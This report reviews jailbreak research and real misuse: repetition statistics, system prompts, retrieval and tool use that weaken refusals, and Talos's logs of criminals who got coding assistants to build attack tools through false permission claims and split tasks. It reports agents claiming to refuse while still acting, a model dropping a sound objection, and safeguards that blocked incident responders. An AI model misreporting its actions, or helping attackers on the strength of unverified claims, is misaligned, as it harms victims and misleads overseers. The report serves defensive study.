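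Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often repetition alone produces a harmful answer. They put each plain request to a small version of Llama 2 50 times, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and counted the request as successful if any answer was harmful. The success rate was 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier evaluation had scored 88% on the same model, but the judges were not identical, so the five-point difference means little. Researchers who propose an elaborate jailbreak should show that it works better than repeating the plain request.

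Finally, the same model may be tested alone or inside a product. Cisco tested models without a product's filters, whereas FAR.AI attacked models with their developers' safeguards running. A high attack success rate for a model tested alone shows that the model needs protection, but not that people can misuse the finished product. Two products built on the same model may also have different rates, for example because their operators wrote different system prompts.

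### What repeated tries do to a low success rate

If each try has a chance $p$ of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The term $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that every try fails. If each try has a 2% chance of success, the chance that 100 tries all fail is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

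Real tries are not independent, partly because some requests are much easier to get through than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the chance of success as unknown, instead of applying one average rate to every request. The following made-up examples all have an average success rate of 2% on the first try, but they lead to very different results after 100:

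| How the chances are spread | Requests that succeed on the first try | Requests that succeed within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance | 2% | About 87% |
| One request in ten has a 20% chance, the rest have none | 2% | About 10% |
| One request in fifty always succeeds, the rest never do | 2% | 2% |

A benchmark that tries each request once cannot distinguish between these cases, so testers have to repeat each request to find out whether persistence would help an attacker.

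The formula can underestimate the danger from an attacker who learns from refusals, because each revised prompt may have a better chance of success than the last. It overestimates the danger if an attacker gains almost nothing by sending variations of an idea that the model reliably detects.

Rate limits slow an attack more than they reduce its chance of success. If a company allows 20 tries a day, 100 tries take five days, but the chance is still 87% in the simple case. The delay helps only if someone uses it to notice the attack and respond. If the company bans the account after ten tries, the chance falls to about 18%, but an attacker who can open ten accounts can still make all 100 tries.

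*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes an attacker who tries one model after another until they give up, attract the attention of a security team or find a model that is weak enough. Unlike a success rate, FAR.AI's cost estimates take the number of tries into account. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every field tested. That figure covers the search for the attack but not the attacker's risk of being caught.

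### Microsoft's tests of whole products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and between 2021 and October 2024 the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. These included models and applications such as "copilots", assistants that connect a model to a user's documents, email or other software.

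The red team starts with the damage a failure could cause and works backwards to how that failure might happen. A model that helps with creative writing may need different tests when a hospital uses it to summarise patient records. For each operation, the team records the system under test, the person being imitated, the techniques used, the weakness exploited and the effect. The person being imitated may be an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into harmful behaviour by accident. The red team finds problems, and the product's developers have to fix them.

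A model's capabilities also affect which attacks are worth trying. An encoded request may fail on a small model only because the model cannot decode it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family were generally better at following instructions, which makes them more useful but may also make them easier to jailbreak. This fits the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues describe.

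Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple, handwritten attacks often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better. Optimised attacks usually require access to a model's internal calculations, which most companies do not provide. The most effective attacks often combined several weaknesses in the system around the model. In one operation, the team used handwritten prompts to learn about an application's internal functions, got the application to produce a script that ran them, and extracted private user data. A benchmark of the model alone would not have revealed this because the model itself has no such functions or data.

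The paper includes five case studies. In one, a model that could read images usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the same kind of request appeared in an image. In another, the team jailbroke a language model and connected it to speech software to build a system that could try to scam people in spoken conversation. This was a proof of concept, and the paper does not report a trial on real victims.

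Two other cases involved no attacker. The team tested how a chatbot responded to people in distress, including those who talked about harming themselves. They also checked an image generator for gender bias by asking for pictures of people such as secretaries and bosses without stating their gender. They generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled them by hand.

The last case was an ordinary software flaw that better safety training would not have prevented. An application that used AI to process videos relied on an outdated component, which let an attacker reach parts of the company's internal network by uploading a specially made file. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

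These cases give limited support to the idea that jailbreaks come from product design. Only the image and scam cases involve jailbreaks, and Microsoft's team blamed both on insufficient safety training of the model. The video application had a serious flaw in the surrounding system, but nobody used it to obtain disallowed output from a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many products were vulnerable to each kind of attack, so their claim about simple attacks is an experienced team's judgement rather than a measured rate.

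The scam case shows how a product can increase the harm from a jailbreak. The speech software let a text generator telephone a victim, although it did not help the attacker get past the model's refusal. A tester who looked only at the model's text would have to guess at the added harm.

Bullwinkel and colleagues do not expect anyone to remove all such weaknesses. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. Regulation can help by requiring better security practices and punishing misuse. Like NIST, they advise developers to assume that a model may produce harmful output, and add that it may reveal any private information in its input.

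### Red-teaming the organisation

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) say companies should test their own decisions as well as their products. Red teaming began in the military as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions, and they argue that AI companies have reduced it to a search for faults in finished models.

One proposal divides red teaming into "micro-level" tests of the model and "macro-level" tests of the system and the organisation. The macro-level tests cover seven stages of a system's life: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Before anyone builds the system, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and how people might misuse the result. During design, it would check whether the planned monitoring could work in practice. Once the system is running, it would check whether staff get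 so many false alarms that they miss real ones, and whether they know how to respond to AI-specific failures.

A product red team would examine things that a prompt benchmark cannot test, such as who reads the alerts when an account keeps sending suspicious requests and who has the authority to suspend it. Majumdar and colleagues recommend including legal, policy and subject experts because technical staff may not notice these problems. They also recommend reviewing the products that use a model when a new jailbreak is discovered, and using knowledge of how people use a product to guide the next tests of the model. Since the same flaw may affect several companies' systems, they propose shared reporting centres that would pass reports to everyone affected.

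Majumdar and colleagues present no trial of their proposal. They acknowledge that it would require companies to reorganise how teams work together, that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to AI, and that suitable tools do not yet exist. A broader definition could also make the term "red teaming" vaguer. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, had already found that it was unclear what the term covered, and warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater".

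Wider tests are also harder to repeat. MLCommons can put the same 264 requests to next year's models and count the unsafe answers again, but a review of an organisation has no fixed number of attempts from which to calculate a success rate. Its findings depend on who takes part, what they are allowed to see and how the product works at the time, so two competent teams could find different problems in the same company. A company with a longer list of problems might also have had a more thorough review.

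Some red-team findings can be easy to check. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that traditional security flaws are usually reproducible, whereas a prompt that produces a harmful answer once may not do so again. Microsoft could therefore more easily confirm a fix to its video application than a fix for a jailbreak. The researchers also suggest turning red-team discoveries into new benchmarks, which would let others repeat tests of a model's behaviour. But a flaw that depends on one product's software or staff can be retested only in that product.

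## One attack, one model, different system prompts

Benchmarks usually test each model in a single default setting, but operators rarely deploy models that way. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Yuna Park and colleagues changed only the system prompt and kept the model and the attack the same. They used ordinary system prompts that weren't meant to affect safety.

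### How the experiment worked

The team used seven open-weight models: four from Meta's Llama family, plus Qwen2.5, Mistral and Vicuna. They tried three automated attacks that need different amounts of access. PAIR needs only the model's answers, and uses a second language model to write and revise the prompts. LAA also uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. AutoDAN needs full access to the model and gradually modifies human-written prompts.

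The researchers used five short personality descriptions from earlier work as system prompts, one for each of the "Big Five" traits in psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The conscientiousness prompt, for example, describes the model as organised, disciplined and cautious. They compared these prompts with the model's default setting.

The researchers first created a jailbreak prompt for each of 50 harmful requests, working against the model in its default setting. They then sent the same prompts to the model under each personality. They turned off the randomness in the model's answers, so any change in the success rate came from the system prompt. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

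### What the personalities changed

In 18 of the 21 pairs of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate above the default. That count overstates the effect, because it compares the worst of five personalities with a single default. In nine of the 18 pairs, the largest rise was only one or two requests out of 50. At least one personality also lowered the success rate in 12 of the 21 pairs. These are some of the results, as percentages:

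| Model and attack | Default | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, LAA | 2 | 14 | 58 | 16 | 10 | 44 |
| Llama-2-13B, LAA | 14 | 38 | 14 | 18 | 6 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LAA | 90 | 82 | 86 | 38 | 52 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN | 54 | 58 | 42 | 36 | 2 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B, PAIR | 16 | 24 | 20 | 24 | 12 | 26 |
| Vicuna-7B, LAA | 96 | 98 | 94 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

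The conscientious personality caused the largest rise, increasing LAA's success rate on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%, or from one successful request to 29. The agreeable personality cut AutoDAN's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%. Without an attack, the harmful requests had a 0% success rate for every model and system prompt.

Each personality's effect on safety depended on the attack and the model. The conscientious prompt made LAA much more successful against Llama-2-7B, but it changed the success of the other two attacks on that model by no more than 4 points, and it made LAA less successful against Llama-3-8B. An operator could not have predicted these differences by reading the system prompt.

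The jump on Llama-2-7B also appeared on a larger set of 520 requests, where LAA succeeded 1.5% of the time by default and 53.9% with the conscientious personality. However, on two other sets of harmful requests, LAA never succeeded against this model under any of the system prompts. Increasing the randomness raised LAA's default success rate on the original 50 requests from 2% to 20% and narrowed the differences between personalities.

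An attacker would not need to know the system prompt to benefit from it. Park and colleagues also used LAA to prepare prompts against each personality instead of the default, but this brought no overall gain. For about 80% of the requests, LAA produced exactly the same text either way.

### Role prompts that people share

Real products rarely describe their assistant as neurotic, so the team also tried system prompts closer to those people use. They took a public collection of role prompts, removed unsuitable ones, such as those that referred to particular files or brands, and picked 15 at random. They tested these on the two Llama-2 models using LAA.

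All 15 roles made Llama-2-7B more vulnerable. LAA's success rate rose from 2% to between 10% for an executive assistant and 86% for a creative writing coach. On Llama-2-13B, where the default rate was 14%, the rate ranged from 4% for a performance engineer to 64% for a philosophy tutor. Eleven roles raised it and three lowered it. The same role could also affect the two models differently. With the frontend developer role, LAA succeeded 68% of the time against the smaller model but only 6% against the larger one.

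To check whether the exact wording mattered, the team had GPT-4o write ten paraphrases of each personality. On Llama-2-13B, the traits ranked in the same order, with openness the most vulnerable and agreeableness the least. But the attack's average success rates were 6 to 17 points higher with the paraphrases than with the originals, so the meaning of a system prompt accounts for much of its effect, but not all of it.

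### A refusal direction inside the model

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, which it uses to predict the next word. Earlier research found that shifting these numbers along a particular direction makes the model more or less likely to refuse. Park and colleagues looked for something similar in Llama-2-13B. They recorded the model's numbers just before it began each answer and trained a simple formula to separate attacks that would succeed from those that would fail.

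Given one success and one failure, the formula ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. The average score for each system prompt also closely followed its success rate, with a correlation of 0.94. These results are less impressive because the researchers had trained the formula on outcomes under those same system prompts. In a better test, they trained it on the personalities and applied it to the 15 role prompts. It then ranked 89% of pairs correctly, and the correlation fell to 0.61.

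This suggests that an ordinary system prompt can move a model closer to refusing, or further from it, before the model writes anything. It does not prove that this shift causes the jailbreak to succeed, because the researchers only measured the shift and did not alter it.

### Why the risk cannot simply be divided

It is tempting to ask how much of the 58% success rate on Llama-2-7B came from the attack and how much from the system prompt. The experiment gives all four combinations needed to try:

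| | Default system prompt | Conscientious system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% | 0% |
| LAA attack | 2% | 58% |

The attack alone adds 2 points, the system prompt alone adds nothing, and both together add 58. If we count the attack first, it raises the rate from 0% to 2% and the system prompt then raises it to 58%, so the attack gets 2 points and the system prompt gets 56. If we count the system prompt first, it gets 0 points and the attack gets all 58. Both calculations are correct, so how much of the risk we attribute to each depends on which we count first.

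One way to settle this is to average the two orders:

$$\text{attack} = \frac{2 + 58}{2} = 30 \qquad \text{system prompt} = \frac{56 + 0}{2} = 28$$

Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint profit between partners. It treats the attack and the system prompt evenly, and their shares add up to 58. But the shares don't show how much of the effect each one caused, because 56 of the 58 points appear only when both are present, and the average gives half of those to each.

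The result looks even stranger when a system prompt protects the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN alone gives 54%, and adding the agreeable personality system prompt lowers that to 2%. Averaging over the two orders in which the attack and system prompt can be added assigns 28 points to the attack and minus 26 to the system prompt.

Benchmarks count the causes of failure in a particular order without stating it. The "resilience gap" that Maple and colleagues use counts the attack last, so it attributes to the attack every failure beyond those on plain requests. Under that method, the same attack on the same model would account for 2 points in the default setting and 58 with the conscientious personality.

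The success rate would have been 0% without the attack and 2% without the conscientious system prompt. This comparison is more useful than shares that add up to 100%, which understate how much each change could have done, since either one would have prevented almost all of the successes. The operator can change the system prompt but cannot make users stop attacking, which is a practical reason to start with the prompt.

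The choice of model also matters, although it is fixed in this calculation. LAA succeeded against Vicuna at least 94% of the time under every personality, so an operator using Vicuna would gain little from rewording the system prompt in these ways. Choosing another model or adding outside safeguards would help more.

### How far these results apply

The seven models are small, with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and date from 2023 and 2024. Models with newer safety training may react less to a change of system prompt. The prompts also only approximate those in real products, which may include detailed rules and information about the user. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses 100 system prompts modelled on realistic deployments, including safety guidelines and limits on topics, but applies them to a single small model.

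The figures depend on an AI judge. On 100 sample answers, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human experts 92% of the time. Keyword matching, a cheaper method that searches answers for typical refusal phrases, agreed only 62% of the time and counted 53% of the failed attacks as successes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found an even larger difference between keyword matching and an AI judge on other models. Attacks written in less widely used languages had an average success rate of 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with the AI judge.

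Park and colleagues used the keyword method for the two extra sets of requests, so many of those success rates are probably too high. The zeros for Llama-2-7B are more convincing because the keyword method tends to overcount successes. Errors by GPT-4 could explain small differences in the main results, but they would have to vary enormously with the personality to produce a jump from 2% to 58%.

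The team tested the models without classifiers, account checks or other external safeguards, so a finished product might resist the same attacks much better.

### Adding documents

Besides a system prompt, many company assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection and gives the model passages related to the user's question. This should make answers more accurate, and one might expect a carefully chosen collection to make them safer too.

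An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found the opposite. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without the five most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs. They used no jailbreak in this comparison. Eight models gave clearly more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained the safest, with very few unsafe answers in either setting.

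Harmful documents explain only part of the rise. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 31.5% of the time when the retrieved paragraphs included something unsafe, and 7.9% of the time when they were all safe. Because 94.7% of searches returned only safe paragraphs, most of its unsafe answers came from those searches. Sometimes a model put harmless information to harmful use, such as when it used an article about police GPS trackers to give advice on avoiding pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous details from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents.

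An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarise sources looks unlike the requests in safety training, so the model focuses on being helpful. This would be another case of the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues describe. The researchers also changed the instructions when they added the documents, so the comparison cannot completely isolate the documents' effect.

Retrieval made plain harmful questions more dangerous but some jailbreaks less effective. Prompts that the team had optimised to jailbreak a model without documents generally failed once the model received them. Optimising the prompts with documents included helped, but a new prompt could make the search return different documents from those the attacker had prepared for.

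In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tried to separate the effects of the documents more carefully. They gave five small open-weight models harmful questions in four conditions: no documents, documents containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. Three AI judges voted on whether each response was unsafe.

Documents containing the answer made all five models more harmful. With documents on the same topic, three models gave harmful answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often, while Phi-4 gave them slightly more often and Qwen-2.5 noticeably more often. Every model behaved most safely with random documents, so longer input alone did not weaken refusals. Some of that safety came from models saying they could not find the answer rather than refusing to give it.

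The newer results cast some doubt on how often safe documents cause unsafe answers. An and colleagues labelled a document unsafe only when two AI judges agreed, so some of their "safe" paragraphs may have contained part of an answer. Still, Qwen's behaviour supports their claim that related material can lead a model to reveal dangerous knowledge it would otherwise withhold. The capability gain may be small when the answer comes directly from Wikipedia, but it could be larger with a company's private documents.

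### Adding a browser or tools

An operator can also turn a chat model into an agent by letting it use a web browser or other software. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau et al., 2024) tested this with BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks. Each task had a chat version and a browser version. The chat version might ask for a deceptive email, and the browser version would ask the agent to send it.

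Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. The agent based on Llama 3.1 attempted only 10%, so the browser did not affect every model equally. The tasks were reworded slightly for the agents, which may explain part of the difference between chatbot and agent. Putting a long web page in front of the chat requests, to test whether length alone explained the result, made only Gemini 1.5 more compliant.

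Other early comparisons had similar results. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a web agent that did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the model on its own had refused them all. It also reports that putting models inside coding agents made attacks succeed 1.6 times as often on average.

Some of the browser agents apologised, said they could not help and then carried on with the task. Newer models can also claim to refuse a task that they carry out. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) records an agent based on GPT-5.1 that posted a spam review and then said it could not assist with spam. A judge that read only the final message would have counted this as a refusal.

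Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, gave models simulated tools and explicitly malicious tasks that took several steps. Without an attack, Mistral Large 2 refused just 1.1% of them and Llama 3.1 405B refused 88.3%. The researchers also tried adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests to the system prompt, with and without a jailbreak. The refusal rates show another interaction between attack and setting:

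| Model | No attack | No attack, told to refuse | Jailbreak | Jailbreak, told to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 82.6% | 13.6% | 89.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 95.1% | 16.7% | 67.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 32.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The instruction almost completely protected GPT-4o from this jailbreak but did not protect Mistral at all, although Mistral had followed the instruction on some plain requests. GPT-4o's protection might not last, because Andriushchenko and colleagues developed the jailbreak without the instruction and did not later adapt it to get around the instruction.

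More recent work suggests one reason why tools weaken refusals. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same harmful requests in two setups. The model refused 58% of them as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. They then added the parts of the agent's instructions one at a time and measured how clearly the refusal direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The separation weakened most when they added the tool descriptions.

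Those descriptions normally use a rigid, machine-readable format that lists each tool's name and inputs. Rewriting them as simple text with the same meaning restored most of the separation. Keeping the format but replacing the meaningful words with nonsense restored very little of it. The format therefore mattered more than what the tools could do, perhaps because models learn in training to act on text in this format.

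Unlike Park and colleagues, Pan and colleagues also changed the model's internal numbers. They kept the request the same and cancelled part of the shift that the format had caused in those numbers. Refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful tool use fell from 95% to 45%. This is evidence that the shift helps cause the unsafe behaviour, at least in this small model. A stronger correction made most of the output unusable.

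The team used the finding to build SafeKeep, a safeguard that has the same model judge each request, with the tools described in simple text. The agent proceeds only if the model judges the request safe. Across four models, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate on AgentHarm from 23.8% to 70.6%. A similar check that kept the original format reached 45.0%.

With GPT-5.4 mini, SafeKeep handled more tasks correctly than the check in the original format when harmful and harmless tasks were counted together, but it refused fewer of the harmful ones (57.4% against 66.4%). Without either check, GPT-5.4 mini refused only 38.6% of the harmful tasks and Gemini 3.1 Flash 40.3%, so newer models also have weak refusals when they act as agents.

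System prompts also strongly affect newer agents. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in simulated jobs such as handling patient or financial records. The system prompt ended with a warning to check whether an action was authorised, encouragement to use tools freely, or neither. Most of the scenarios used a jailbreak. Fixed rules, rather than an AI judge, determined whether the model had tried to use a tool in a forbidden way.

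Depending on the system prompt, the share of runs without a forbidden attempt varied by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and by 57 for the most sensitive. A large effect is less surprising here than it was with the personalities, because these prompts dealt directly with caution and tool use. Even with the warning, there were 219 cases in which a model refused in words but still attempted the forbidden action. Software that blocked such actions reduced leaks of personal information from all six models, but the models attempted the actions just as often.

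Resistance to an attack can hold across system prompts. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted handwritten prompt injections in a browser under four different system prompts, including one that told it to follow any instructions on the page. However, the same model often failed when similar attacks reached it through files in a coding tool.

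## What criminals typed into coding assistants

Laboratory tests can show which attacks work, but not which ones criminals use. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published an analysis of what attackers had typed into Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. All four can act as coding assistants, which write software, run commands on a computer and fix errors with little supervision.

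### What the logs contained

Coding assistants record the user's prompts on the machine where they run. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reports that the attackers accidentally exposed these records online. Talos describes its collection as "a significant corpus" but does not say how many logs, attackers or prompts it includes. One attacker left 64 sessions, while another left two very long ones in which the assistant took more than 4,200 actions. Talos recovered no conversation from a third attacker, only the instructions written for the assistant and the programs and data that the project produced.

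The attackers used the assistants mainly to write malicious software, run criminal schemes on a larger scale and look for security flaws. For example, a French-speaking attacker turned public research on one flaw into a system for stealing passwords and other secrets. The target list contained 9,180 internet hosts, and the file names suggest the attacker collected data from 54 of them.

Talos found that attackers most often claimed to have permission or to own the target, and the model complied without proof. Others described the work as a hacking competition or as part of a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its systems. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or similar tricks.

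Some more careful attackers split a harmful project into parts that looked harmless on their own, or described each part in neutral language. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the whole plan. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted.

Product features also helped the criminals. Some assistants can remember information between sessions, and one fraudster used this to store a claim that every target was already approved. The French-speaking attacker had authorised 121 kinds of command in advance, so the assistant could run them with few interruptions. Such settings give users control over what an assistant does, but they don't protect other people when the user is the attacker.

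The models sometimes refused. One would not test a company's systems until the user showed proof of permission. In another set of logs, a model refused to attack a live website and recognised a fake staff form meant to steal passwords. But elsewhere in the same logs, a short claim of ownership was enough to get help with guessing passwords. A Spanish-speaking attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a model that had refused, then switched to an "uncensored" one that did the work.

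Talos concludes that guardrails "accomplished little" when they engaged, but in its own examples, refusals slowed some attackers and drove at least one to another model. Jailbreaking the first model would have added little to that attacker's capabilities, because the second model was already good enough.

### The denial-of-service operator

A distributed denial-of-service attack floods a website or network with traffic from many machines until it stops working. One attacker asked an assistant for software that could do this, supposedly to test the protection on a home network. The assistant asked some questions about the target, accepted the answers and built the tool. The attacker seemed to know little about programming and left nearly all the development to the assistant.

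Once the tool existed, the attacker's messages hinted at its real purpose. The attacker complained that machines were failing to connect, mentioned Android televisions and asked the model to remove the authentication. The model began to resist, which Talos thinks was probably because so many machines were connecting. The attacker insisted that they were virtual machines (simulated computers), but the model kept resisting.

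By then the attacker had the basic tool and seemed to control nearly 2,000 televisions. Talos does not report that the attacker used the tool against anyone. The model's late resistance still helped somewhat, because the attacker could not fix the software alone and had to argue with the model over each repair. But neither a refusal nor a ban could remove code that was already on the attacker's machine.

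At the start, the model had only the attacker's story to go on, which was plausible because people do test their own networks. It could have asked for proof of ownership, but a document pasted into a conversation is easy to fake. A check by the provider, outside the conversation, would have been harder to get past.

### The bulk mailer

The second case involved a bulk email platform. Its operator had tens of millions of addresses and wanted to know which still worked. The platform sent each address a real message, disguised as a privacy-policy update from a social site called Tubely, and recorded whether it arrived and whether anyone opened it.

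The operator asked the model whether the plan was legal. The model distinguished between cleaning up a company's own mailing list and writing to people on unrelated lists. It pointed out that customers of BigBasket, a shopping service, had never signed up to Tubely, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator argued about the law, the model conceded part of the argument but still called the messages deceptive.

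The operator then claimed that Tubely had once had about 50 million members and that these were their addresses. The model accepted this without evidence and reversed its judgement, writing that "the ethical question evaporates". It also explained away the names of the lists, suggesting they were just labels chosen by the operator's staff. The operator had never said this, and had elsewhere described the lists as separate audiences, such as shoppers and gamers.

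Talos also found complaints from 2009 to 2011 that Tubely had taken people's address books and sent invitations to their contacts. The model may have lacked this history, but it had the list names. In this case, the missing proof of ownership mattered less than how readily the model dropped a sound objection, which better training might correct.

The operator knew a lot about email but much less about programming, so the model did most of the engineering, though not very well. The messages failed a standard authentication check throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began to limit them. The model later wrote a series of messages that exploited a political rivalry in India to promote a mobile game, but Talos could not confirm that the operator sent them.

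### Whether a false claim is a jailbreak

Axios calls the attackers' methods "simple jailbreaks". A lie can be a jailbreak if the term covers any way of getting output that the provider has disallowed. For example, if a provider allows attack tools only for authorised testing, an attacker can get around that rule by falsely claiming to have permission.

But the model may be answering a dual-use request with no way to check who is asking. Talos describes one user who gave an assistant a list of permitted and forbidden targets from a real bug bounty and produced more than 40 findings with its help. Talos judged this person a legitimate researcher. An attacker could write much the same instructions, and the model would have only the text to tell the two apart.

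A claim of permission is little help in telling attackers from honest users, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with testing a network, and ten of them are attackers. All ten claim to have permission, as do 495 of the 990 honest users. A model that accepts the claim helps every attacker, while one that rejects it turns away about 50 honest users for each attacker it stops.

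The word "jailbreak" fits some cases in the logs better than others. The fraudster who stored a claim of approval also told the model not to refuse or question anything, which is a direct attempt to override its safety training. The denial-of-service operator mainly lied about a fact the model could not check. When attackers split a project into separate requests, each request may be acceptable, and only someone who sees them all together can see the harm.

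Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Talos, had hoped for more protection but told Axios that the models also have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. Vetting those people before giving them fuller access would add a check that the conversation doesn't provide.

### How representative the logs are

Talos could study only attackers who had left their files exposed. The lack of encoded prompts in this collection shows that some attackers can manage without them. Such prompts may not be rare overall, though, because more careful attackers may use more sophisticated prompts and keep their logs private.

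Talos also does not report how many harmful requests the attackers made or how many the models refused, so readers cannot calculate an attack success rate from its analysis. An attacker who got help on the tenth try would still look like a success, while someone who gave up after the first refusal would have left little for Talos to report.

Talos says the weakness was "across the board" and not specific to one model or platform, but it does not identify the model and version in each case. FAR.AI's tests found large differences between companies' models. Without knowing which models and versions the attackers used, we cannot tell whether the better-protected ones also resisted these attackers better.

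Intent is also uncertain, because Talos had to infer from the files whether someone was a criminal, a careless beginner or an authorised tester. It says this was often difficult in cases involving security research.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in Biasini's advice to companies, "Don't trust model guardrails". That interest gives more reason to doubt the sweeping conclusions than to doubt the individual cases, because the cases include refusals that count against Cisco's argument.

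### What AI companies have found

AI companies can also study misuse through their own records of what people ask their models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a far better organised operation than most in the Talos logs. Anthropic attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

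The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the practical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators, such as reporting stolen passwords that did not work.

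This well-funded group used the same two methods that Talos found, a false claim of permission and a divided task. Anthropic calls the prompts "carefully crafted", but much of the skill went into the software that coordinated the tasks. The model had not recognized the attack from individual requests, but Anthropic detected the sustained activity through account monitoring in mid-September 2025, after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it found them and notified victims. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks.

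Google reports similar behaviour with its Gemini models. In one case, Gemini refused to help someone find weaknesses in a compromised system, then helped when the person claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. The attacker kept using that excuse for several weeks. Google disabled the attacker's accounts and used the case to strengthen its classifiers and the model.

In a more recent example from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a hacking group told Gemini to act as a security expert while it looked for flaws in routers and other devices. Google calls this a simple form of prompt injection, but under NIST's distinction it is a jailbreak because the attacker is the user.

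*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% had misused Claude Code. Around two-thirds had used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 6.5% had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Like Talos, the paper does not report how many requests Claude refused. It includes only accounts whose activities were known in enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not apply to all banned accounts.

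The two studies seem to disagree about how much skill matters, but they measured different things. Talos judged the quality of what attackers made with AI and found that it depended largely on skill. Beginners got crude tools that they could not improve, while experts built impressive ones. Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.28, between an attacker's technical sophistication and the rest of the risk score that Anthropic had assigned. That score also covers the attacker's threat profile and the harm that might follow, and a beginner's crude tool can still be dangerous.

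Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, some of which involved stolen access to Claude. The company warns that it chose notable cases rather than typical ones. It found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against it. This is weak evidence that the safeguards work, since attackers may have had other reasons to use older models and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

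False claims of permission appear both in companies' reports, which can cover only the attackers they catch, and in Talos's findings, which could cover only attackers who exposed their files. The overlap is significant because the two kinds of sample have different gaps.

They also support monitoring a user's behaviour over time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach based on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. That becomes harder when someone uses different companies' models at different stages of an operation, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that some attackers do, because each company then has only part of the pattern.

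### When refusals hinder defenders

Stricter refusals would also affect people trying to stop an attack. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code and commands.

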